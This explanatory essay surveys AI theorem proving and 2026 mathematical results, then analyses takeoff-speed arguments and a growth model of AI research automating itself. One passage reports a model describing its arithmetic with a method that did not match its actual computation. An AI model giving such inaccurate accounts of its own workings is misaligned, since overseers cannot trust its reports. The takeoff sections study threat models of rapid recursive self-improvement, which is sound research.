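AlphaProof became known for its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points were one short of a gold medal. The systems had easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

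Lean also had little to do with finding the answers that several problems required as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. In Wieser's (2025) forum thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader quotes the *Nature* paper's explanation that the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, generated hundreds of candidate answers. The right one was among them for every such problem, and AlphaProof then had to prove it correct.

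A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, each solving five of the six problems. Asher (2025) notes that OpenAI's model used no tools, including Lean, and had about as much time as the students. People graded the proofs. A general-purpose network can therefore write long, valid arguments without a program checking each step.

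Systems that use Lean improved as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one, Aristotle, at the gold-medal standard for the 2025 Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition for university students, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle combines a search like AlphaProof's with informal reasoning, so even among provers that use Lean, the trend is towards combining formal and informal reasoning.

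### How much comes from guessing and how much from checking

The network's guesses limit the combinatorial explosion that hampered earlier provers, and the checker keeps mistakes from building up. Without a checker, a network that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would complete a 50-step proof without a mistake only about once in 200 attempts. With a checker that catches each mistake immediately, it would need an average of only about 56 tries at individual steps to finish the proof. This example exaggerates what Lean can do, because Lean checks only whether a step is valid, and the network has to judge whether the step helps to complete the proof.

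*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems in Lean from Google DeepMind and others, allows a rough comparison. One of its tests has 100 statements that are not open problems. Half are research results that already have a proof in ordinary language, and the rest are simpler, such as textbook exercises. Language models tried them once without feedback, and then over many turns with access to Lean:

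| Model | One attempt, no feedback | Many turns with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |

Access to Lean roughly doubled the scores, but checking does not explain the whole gain. A model that takes many turns also does more computation. Without feedback, a model must write correct code on the first attempt, so it can fail because it gets the name of a theorem in Lean's library wrong, even if its mathematical idea is sound. The scores with Lean also come from single runs.

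On the same test, a slightly improved AlphaProof, without its extra training on each problem, proved 43.1 percent of the statements with 1,000 simulations (rounds of search) per problem, and 16 times as many simulations raised that to 48.7 percent. A system that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with feedback from Lean and calls to AlphaProof proved 66 percent, while Gemini alone proved 22.2 percent. Better guesses and an outline of the proof seem to help more than a longer search with the same network.

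The guesses also depend on what people have already written. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains more than 255,000 proofs. Kripner and Straka first trained their network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, because valid and varied tactics are hard to generate at first. With 16 attempts per problem, the network then proved 50.8 percent of a set of mostly school-level competition problems, whereas the best provers exceed 99 percent. Their network used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. AlphaProof is another example of a short learning rule acquiring a great deal of content, here from human mathematics and a huge amount of practice.

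AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses an automatic test instead of a proof checker. A language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects, and the test scores what they find. A score can show that one object is better than another, but it can't prove that the better one is the best possible. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and equaled that result for 36. It worked better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", for reasons nobody could explain.

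### The results of 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated. Because the program checks only the answer, a model can score points with reasoning that a mathematician would reject. Epoch's June 2026 update also addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

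Open research problems have no known solutions to check a proof against. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. According to its later page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an early version of Astra found ten new results, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised every argument in Lean. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had tried without success.

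On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. These figures don't give a success rate, because OpenAI left out less significant results and a family may cover more than one problem. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

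Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about manuscripts without a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data.

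Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Experts could not have read all 722 manuscripts in a day, so three withdrawals out of 722 is only a lower limit on the error rate, and the true rate among the unformalised results is unknown.

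The most thoroughly examined result is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. This result covers the two that allow a force. Mint reports that the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took 17.

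The Lean proof uses the statement of the problem from *Formal Conjectures*, which confirms that the changes to it are only technical. This is reassuring because it means OpenAI did not write the statement to suit its proof. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the formal proof supports the theorem but not the paper's argument for it. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

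In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method for satisfying a list of logical conditions takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. This claim bears on the argument that general intelligence must use heuristics. Genewein and colleagues call it and a similar result from Claude "candidate refutations". If either holds up, the best possible methods are faster than most specialists thought. But the problem would still be NP-hard, and the time could still grow faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, so the argument would survive in a slightly weaker form.

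### Does mathematical training carry over?

If practice in mathematics improved reasoning in general, a mathematics-only system might be a route to AGI. Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether it does in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They evaluated more than 20 open models trained to reason on mathematics, on other reasoning such as science questions and programming, and on tasks such as following instructions. To measure transfer, they divided each model's percentage gain outside mathematics by its percentage gain in mathematics. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields.

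Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce solutions that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance in other fields too, while supervised training often made it worse at general tasks. Supervised training also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

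Mathematics is the same subject in both cases, so the difference must come from the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. It found that a model forgets more the further training moves its answers on the new task from its original ones. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less, because the model learns from answers it already produces. In a small experiment, supervised training on examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The harm therefore comes from training on examples unlike the model's own answers, not from supervised training itself.

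Which skills improve also depends on the model's pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in six fields and tested whether training in each field improved performance in the others. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved easily with training in other fields. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that data, required training in the same field. This suggests that some of the apparent transfer comes from making better use of abilities the model already had from pretraining.

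Morishita and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing formal reasoning itself. They generated artificial exercises in multi-step deduction, with invented facts and distractions, and trained language models on them. The models improved less on tasks that were less like the exercises. Scores rose by up to 30 points on tests of logical reasoning and by up to 10 on mathematics and programming, but by only 5 on a broad collection of difficult tasks.

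All these experiments began with models already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. They show that training in mathematics or logic can improve a fairly general system, but they give no reason to expect that a system trained only on mathematics would learn to plan a holiday or settle a quarrel. AlphaProof's network outputs tactics and estimates for Lean, so it cannot attempt such tasks. The systems that are good at both mathematics and other things learned mathematics as part of much broader training.

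### What researchers find inside the networks

Researchers can't tell from a correct answer how a network reached it. They have traced the computation in a few cases, mostly in arithmetic, where they know the exact answer and can test every step of their explanation.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, the answer for 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those sums but failed on the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

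By then the network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents a number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles, so the angle depends only on the remainder after dividing by 113. The network scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Each term equals 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network uses five values of k, and no wrong answer scores that high on all five.

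The network learned this compact, exact method in training; nobody programmed it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small changes to a network's design or starting values can lead it to learn a different method, or several that run in parallel.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, traced how Llama 3 and other large language models do simple arithmetic. It found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might favour answers between 150 and 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers below 165. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics" because no single neuron or rule does the subtraction.

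Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a different account of similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that the models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method much like the rotation in Nanda and colleagues' network. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 responds once every ten numbers, and a rotation that repeats every ten numbers can produce that pattern. Whether a network contains an algorithm or a collection of heuristics can therefore depend on the level of description.

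Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines approximate and exact calculation when it adds. To add 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation came from what people write about arithmetic and didn't match the model's own computation.

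The part of the network that combines 6 and 9 was also active in different contexts, such as when a table of astronomical data required the same addition. A learned shortcut can therefore be quite general. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arithmetic is also much simpler than research mathematics, and none of these studies explains how a network finds the key idea of a long proof. They are still evidence against the assumption that a system that produces formal reasoning must reason formally inside.

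### What a proof checker cannot supply

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* claims that Lean makes AlphaProof's results as reliable as the axioms of mathematics and completely eliminates hallucinations. This is nearly true of the proof of a given formal statement, but Kripner and Straka found that a program other software uses to communicate with Lean had accepted invalid proofs, so they rechecked every final proof separately. The larger difficulties lie in the statement and in the reasons for proving it.

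A formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and 1/0 equals 0. If the author overlooks such conventions, the formal statement can be false or trivially true even though the original problem is neither. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. An audit of their test set of 100 statements found at least 14 more mismatches. Seven had small changes in meaning and were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

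Formal reasoning helps to expose such mistakes. If AlphaProof quickly proves or disproves a famous conjecture, the statement is most likely faulty, so the maintainers run it regularly to find errors. Attempts to formalise one question by the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that it was missing several conditions and led to a more precise version, though a person still had to decide what the question should have been.

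In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind particle physics, which is part of another Millennium Problem. The dispute over this announcement is mostly about what the theorem states. A critic's blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the Lean proof shows only that certain approximations have a limit, not that the limit has the properties the theory needs. The post quotes the official description of the problem, which specifically excludes such a result unless other techniques establish those properties. A later post by the same critic, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the physicists who assessed the material had mostly checked that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Neither that check nor Lean can determine whether the theorem is the one the prize requires.

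A checker also doesn't test whether a problem is new or worth solving. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, which the mathematician who lists the problems had missed. Similarly, *Formal Conjectures* has marked 17 problems in one of its sets of open problems as solved, but three of them already had solutions when the set was made.

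Hao Wang's program of the 1950s could prove theorems but produced mostly trivial ones when left to choose its own. Current models may be better at choosing. Infobae reports that some mathematicians who read OpenAI's manuscripts suspected the model had chosen the questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. Choosing a good problem requires judging what would be useful or surprising. So does explaining the solution, and even a true theorem is hard to build on if no one understands it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes an experienced mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

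Finally, a proof can't establish facts about the world. OpenAI also described its results as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. The critic replies that the theory in question has no Higgs field and that, even with one, it would disagree with experiments. Lean could still accept every line of the proof, because it doesn't check the theory against experiments. Similarly, the Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, while water consists of molecules. A proof that their solutions break down therefore shows a limit of the equations and doesn't predict that real water will behave this way.

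Most of what people do is harder to state formally than physics. When a doctor chooses a treatment or a driver diagnoses a flat battery, most of the judgement goes into the premises, which Lean can't check. AlphaProof could train on 80 million problems because a program could check its proofs. For tasks like the doctor's, developers need another source of feedback, such as human judgement or the results of trying things out.

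## From the structure of intelligence to the speed of takeoff

Few fields outside mathematics give feedback as quickly as Lean does. This may hardly matter on the simple-core view, but on the accumulated-content view an AI might have to learn skills and facts at whatever pace each field allows. Writers often infer takeoff speed from the structure of intelligence in this way, but the inference is weaker than it looks.

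### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky defended a hard takeoff, which both men called "foom". His argument was roughly this:

1. General intelligence depends mostly on a few deep insights.
2. An AI that has those insights can use each improvement in itself to find the next.
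3. It can do this inside one project, without needing much from other projects.
4. So one project's AI could get far ahead of everyone else before they could react.

Hanson's argument for a soft takeoff was roughly the opposite:

1. Competence depends mostly on a large amount of accumulated content.
2. Many different projects produce this content, and they gain by trading with and copying one another.
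3. So AI will improve gradually across the whole economy, and no project will get far ahead.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. The company keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

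The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

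Suppose a tool needs 5,000 small insights and each person contributes two a year. A team of 20 would take 125 years, while a community of 10,000 would take three months. A brilliant founder who supplied ten of the insights on the first day would barely shorten either time.

Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Engelbart's tools changed how his team wrote and shared documents, but not how well the team could think. Even if the tools had made a quarter of the work instantaneous, the team would have finished projects only a third faster. An AI that improves its own thinking could speed up the other three quarters too.

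An AI project might also overcome the shortage of people by running 10,000 copies of a program that is as good as an engineer, which would give it its own large community of the kind Hanson describes. This is a strong reply to the arithmetic but a weaker one to the point about users, because 10,000 copies of one program may have the same ideas and miss the same faults. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical language models gain from working together.

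Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows if competitors can copy each other, if they share standards, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, but he and Hanson disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI.

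Both arguments combine a claim about intelligence with a claim about competition, and the first claim can be true even if the second is false. If the deep insights exist but their discoverers publish them, AI could improve very quickly everywhere without any project getting far ahead. If intelligence needs a huge amount of content, the project with the most computers might still collect it first and keep it secret.

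The record since 2008 supports Hanson's account of how AI improves. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. That doesn't rule out a large insight that nobody has had yet.

### An undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that there is such an insight. He thinks researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". In his view, language models lack this core, and their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

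Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The genome must contain the instructions for building the cortex, but it is too small to specify the brain's wiring connection by connection. Its roughly three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold about 750 megabytes, while recording even one bit about each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take more than 12,000 gigabytes. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain.

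This is good evidence that a compact learning system can produce general intelligence, at least when it develops in a human society. It doesn't show that an adult mind is simple, because much of what an adult knows comes from decades of experience. Also, 750 megabytes isn't an especially small program. Legg's theorem doesn't refute Byrnes, because it rules out only a short predictor that is guaranteed to learn every simple sequence, and the brain isn't guaranteed to do that.

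Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI begins to do anything impressive, it would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He thinks the transition would take two years at most, and that a single training run might even cover all of it.

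He also expects the new AI to need very little computing power, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card to train and run it. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build it, and governments could not control it by watching large data centres.

Byrnes argues that once researchers understand how the brain learns, they could run its learning algorithm faster, enlarge it and make copies. Unlike Good and Yudkowsky, he doesn't rely on AI that improves AI. He expects self-improvement to shorten the takeoff only slightly, because a system good enough to do excellent AI research would already be extremely capable at everything else.

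The estimate of 30 person-years is less extreme than it sounds, because Byrnes starts counting late. He thinks most of the work comes before the new AI can do anything that language models can't, and he guesses that this AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman after that takes little more. He argues that language models, by contrast, quickly reach a high level by imitating people but are then limited by what people know.

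The new theorems of 2026 are some evidence against such a ceiling. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is unusual because a program can check the results, and that founding a company and running it without help is a better test.

### How the critics answered Byrnes

One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a valuable algorithm already if it existed. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, and that many elegant proofs were hard to discover. This is a fair reply, but it only shows that an undiscovered core is possible.

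The commenter who replied in most detail on the essay's page accepts that there may be a new kind of AI but denies that it would arrive so suddenly. Researchers would probably build an inefficient version first and run it on far more computers than the final version would need. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a large data centre would have a system that could do much of AI research. Developers could also combine the early version with language models, which would make the change smoother still.

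The critic also objects that a simple idea can take a long time to get working well. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. Another commenter applies the same point to the brain, whose algorithm may combine some 20 separate innovations because evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful by itself. Researchers who found only a few of these innovations might have a weak or very expensive AGI, and would still have a lot of work to do.

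Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the parts wouldn't be impressive, so the period he is estimating wouldn't have started. This answer defends the estimate but makes it less informative. If 19 of the 20 innovations must be in place before anyone counts the system as impressive, the final stage is almost guaranteed to be short. A short final stage would still matter for safety, because the public would get little warning, but it wouldn't show that the whole path is short.

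AlphaZero itself is a doubtful precedent. According to the same critic, an earlier version of the program gained about two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for every tenfold increase in computing. Going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, might therefore take 30 to 300 times as much computing. The critic expects a smaller gain, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

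Byrnes asks what could hold progress back for years without also preventing the early, impressive results. The critic answers that inefficient use of computing could. An early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain, and each tenfold improvement could take considerable work. Who is right depends on how efficient the first impressive version is, and the cortex gives no direct evidence about that.

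### Is generality all or nothing?

Byrnes describes a short distance between unimpressive AI and superintelligence. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares general intelligence to a universal computer, which can run every program given enough time and memory. A simple machine that falls just short of universality can't run some programs at all.

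Ruthenis thinks human generality is similar. People can form a concept of an unfamiliar system, such as a new game or an atomic nucleus, and immediately use that concept to make plans. On his account, a language model has an immense store of ready-made methods that it adapts to each problem, but it lacks the ability to create fundamentally new ones. If training ever produced that ability, the AI would already have vast knowledge to apply it to, so it might suddenly become far more capable than people.

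The comparison with computers counts against him in one respect, because universality is a very low threshold. Some extremely simple systems are universal, and that doesn't make them useful. Ordinary computers have been universal for decades, apart from their limited memory. AIXI can use every computable model of the world for planning, but its practical approximations play only small games. In practice, a system's capability depends on how quickly it finds good models and plans, and that can improve gradually.

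A gradual change can also look like a threshold. Suppose each new idea leads a system to q further ideas on average. One idea then produces 1/(1 − q) ideas in total, counting itself. At q = 0.5 the total is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At q = 1 the sum becomes infinite. An observer who saw only the results might think the system had gained a new faculty between 0.99 and 1, even though it had not changed in kind.

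Even a real threshold would not guarantee a hard takeoff. Ruthenis concedes that people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size, and that a new general ability might at first be weak and seldom used. An AI could develop far faster than human culture did, but that speed would come from its computing power, stored knowledge and ability to copy itself, not from generality alone.

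### Many heuristics and no single mind

The 2026 online essay *The Anti-Singularity* takes the opposite position, that no general-purpose intelligence exists apart from the trial and error of evolution. It starts from Jiayi Weng's proposal that developers stop looking for beautiful general methods of learning and let language models tirelessly write and refine heuristics for each task. Its example is a set of heuristics that GPT-5.4 generated for playing the video game Doom. If this is how AI develops, the future might contain a huge variety of specialised systems, which people would tend like gardeners.

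The argument relies on computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome you can find only by running them. His example, Rule 30, colours each square in a row black or white according to the three squares above it. Nobody knows a shortcut to the colour of the middle square in the millionth row, so a computer has to work through the rows before it. The essay suggests that biology is full of such processes, and that a superintelligence would also need trial and error to understand them.

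That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could design a perfect drug by thought alone, but a much weaker reason to expect people to remain in charge. A commenter points out that a general system wrote the Doom heuristics, and that a more capable one could create and manage specialised programs in every field. The essay's author replies that such a central manager would suffer from the confusion and conflicting goals of any bureaucracy, and that simpler agents trading with each other would do better. This may be true of some tasks, but the author gives no evidence that it holds in general, and considers a good singularity more likely than this outcome.

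A world of heuristics could also change quickly. According to the essay, an AI might try millions of possibilities in the time a person takes to try one. Progress would then be very fast where the trials run on a computer, but much slower in medicine, where a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Hutter raises a different obstacle, which is that intelligence may have a maximum even if computers keep getting faster. On the scale he developed with Legg, that maximum is AIXI's score.

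Hutter thinks machines could plausibly be much more intelligent than people, since people are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. But he can't rule out that people are already close to the maximum and achieve their goals about as well as possible. If so, an AI with enormous computing power but similar access to information would be better than people but still comprehensible to them.

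A small difference in score might also have large consequences. Hutter compares this to races where a fraction of a second decides who wins everything, though he calls the analogy weak. Two programs that play chess almost perfectly could have nearly the same score even if one usually beat the other.

The argument therefore limits how far an intelligence explosion could go, but gives little indication of how long it would take. An AI could reach the maximum in a week or in a century. The maximum is also that of an agent no computer can run, so the highest level real machines can reach may be much lower. As machines approach that level, each improvement would presumably become smaller or harder to find.

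### A model of the feedback loop

A simple growth model shows how much depends on the difficulty of further improvements. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do on the same computers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that AI labour equals A. Suppose also that reaching level A takes a cumulative amount of research equal to

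A^(1/r).

The number r measures the returns to research. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies the software level by four if r = 2, but by only about 1.4 if r = ½.

To double A, the total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile the AI labour force has also doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

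times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results for different values of r are:

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.3, 10.6 | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 12, 13, 14 | 14.5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With r = 2, that time is 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, compared with 48 months in Yudkowsky's calculation about the speed of computers. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

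Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal mathematically, but less over the next few years. Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 shortens the time to a thousandfold improvement by only about seven years. The length of the first doubling can matter more. If it takes one month and r is exactly 1, the same improvement takes ten months, which would be a hard takeoff even though the doublings never get shorter.

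We also shouldn't expect r to stay constant. If software can only improve so far, r must eventually fall, and growth then follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to stop growth in any real system long before it becomes infinite, though they say nobody knows when this would happen for AI.

### What the past suggests about r

If research and software have both grown at steady rates, r equals the number of times software has doubled for each doubling of cumulative research. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that allows a rough estimate of the same kind for computer chips. It found that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. If chips doubled about every two years, they doubled about 20 times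 in four decades, so r was about 5. Even though research became much harder, the returns were well above the level that the model needs for an explosion.

This estimate doesn't carry over directly to software, and it ignores the rising cost of factories and equipment. For AI software, r depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the figure Genewein and colleagues use. If research effort means the number of researchers, and that number grows by 50 percent a year, r is log 3 / log 1.5, or about 2.7, which leads to an explosion in the model. If it means the computing that researchers use, and that grows fourfold a year, like the computing used in the largest training runs, r is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8, which leads to a slowdown.

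Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 from evidence on past software progress that an explosion is possible, because the feedback from AI that does AI research could overcome diminishing returns. In the model, this means r could be greater than 1. Their conclusion depends on whether past trends continue after AI systems replace people and whether faster thinking is enough without more computers.

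### The dispute over computing

Besides thinking, AI researchers train models to test their ideas, which takes computing power. The model above leaves out these experiments, and including them can reverse its result.

Suppose the number of computers is fixed and research output grows with the square root of AI labour, because additional researchers share the same machines. Each doubling of A then increases the rate of research by a factor of only 1.41. With r = 2, three successive doublings take 12 months each, so growth is steady instead of explosive. If extra researchers add nothing because every machine is already busy, the doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months.

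The disagreement is mainly about how far good thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, learn more from small models and stop failed runs early. Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and a full-size test may need most of a company's computers for weeks.

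Also in 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this with data from four leading AI companies. They fitted two economic models and found that computing and research labour could largely replace each other in one, but not in the other, which took into account how large the leading AI models had become. We therefore can't settle the question from past data, partly because no company has ever had far more good researchers than it had computing power for.

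### Where heuristics enter the model

The growth model assumes only that AI systems do research and that research improves them. It contains nothing about logic, proof or heuristics, so an intelligence made entirely of heuristics could take off quickly if it was good at finding more of them.

In an extreme version of the accumulated-content view, an AI's level A is the number of useful heuristics it has, and each new one takes the same amount of research. Total research is then proportional to A, so r is 1 and the AI's level doubles at regular intervals. If existing heuristics make new ones easier to find, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If the easy ones run out, as they did for Eurisko, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer.

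Genewein and colleagues describe ways an AI could improve recursively without changing its design. An AI can produce proofs, tools and notes that make later work easier, and developers can train its successor on them. AlphaZero similarly improved by learning from the results of its own search while its design stayed fixed. Science and technology helped people in much the same way, while their genes changed very little. An AI can do this faster than people because developers can give what one copy learns to all the others.

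A simple core doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. An AI that, like AIXItl, could improve only by searching through longer programs would gain very little from additional computing power, however simple its algorithm.

The structure of intelligence still matters, because it may affect r and the size of individual steps. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could cause a jump that a smooth curve doesn't describe. But the accumulated-content view doesn't by itself imply a slow takeoff. That conclusion also requires evidence that the content is slow to acquire, even for a large number of fast machines.

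### Four routes and what could slow them

*From AGI to ASI* considers several ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes:

| Route | What could make it fast | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing, larger models and more data | Income from AI pays for further growth | Shortages of good data, money, chips and energy |
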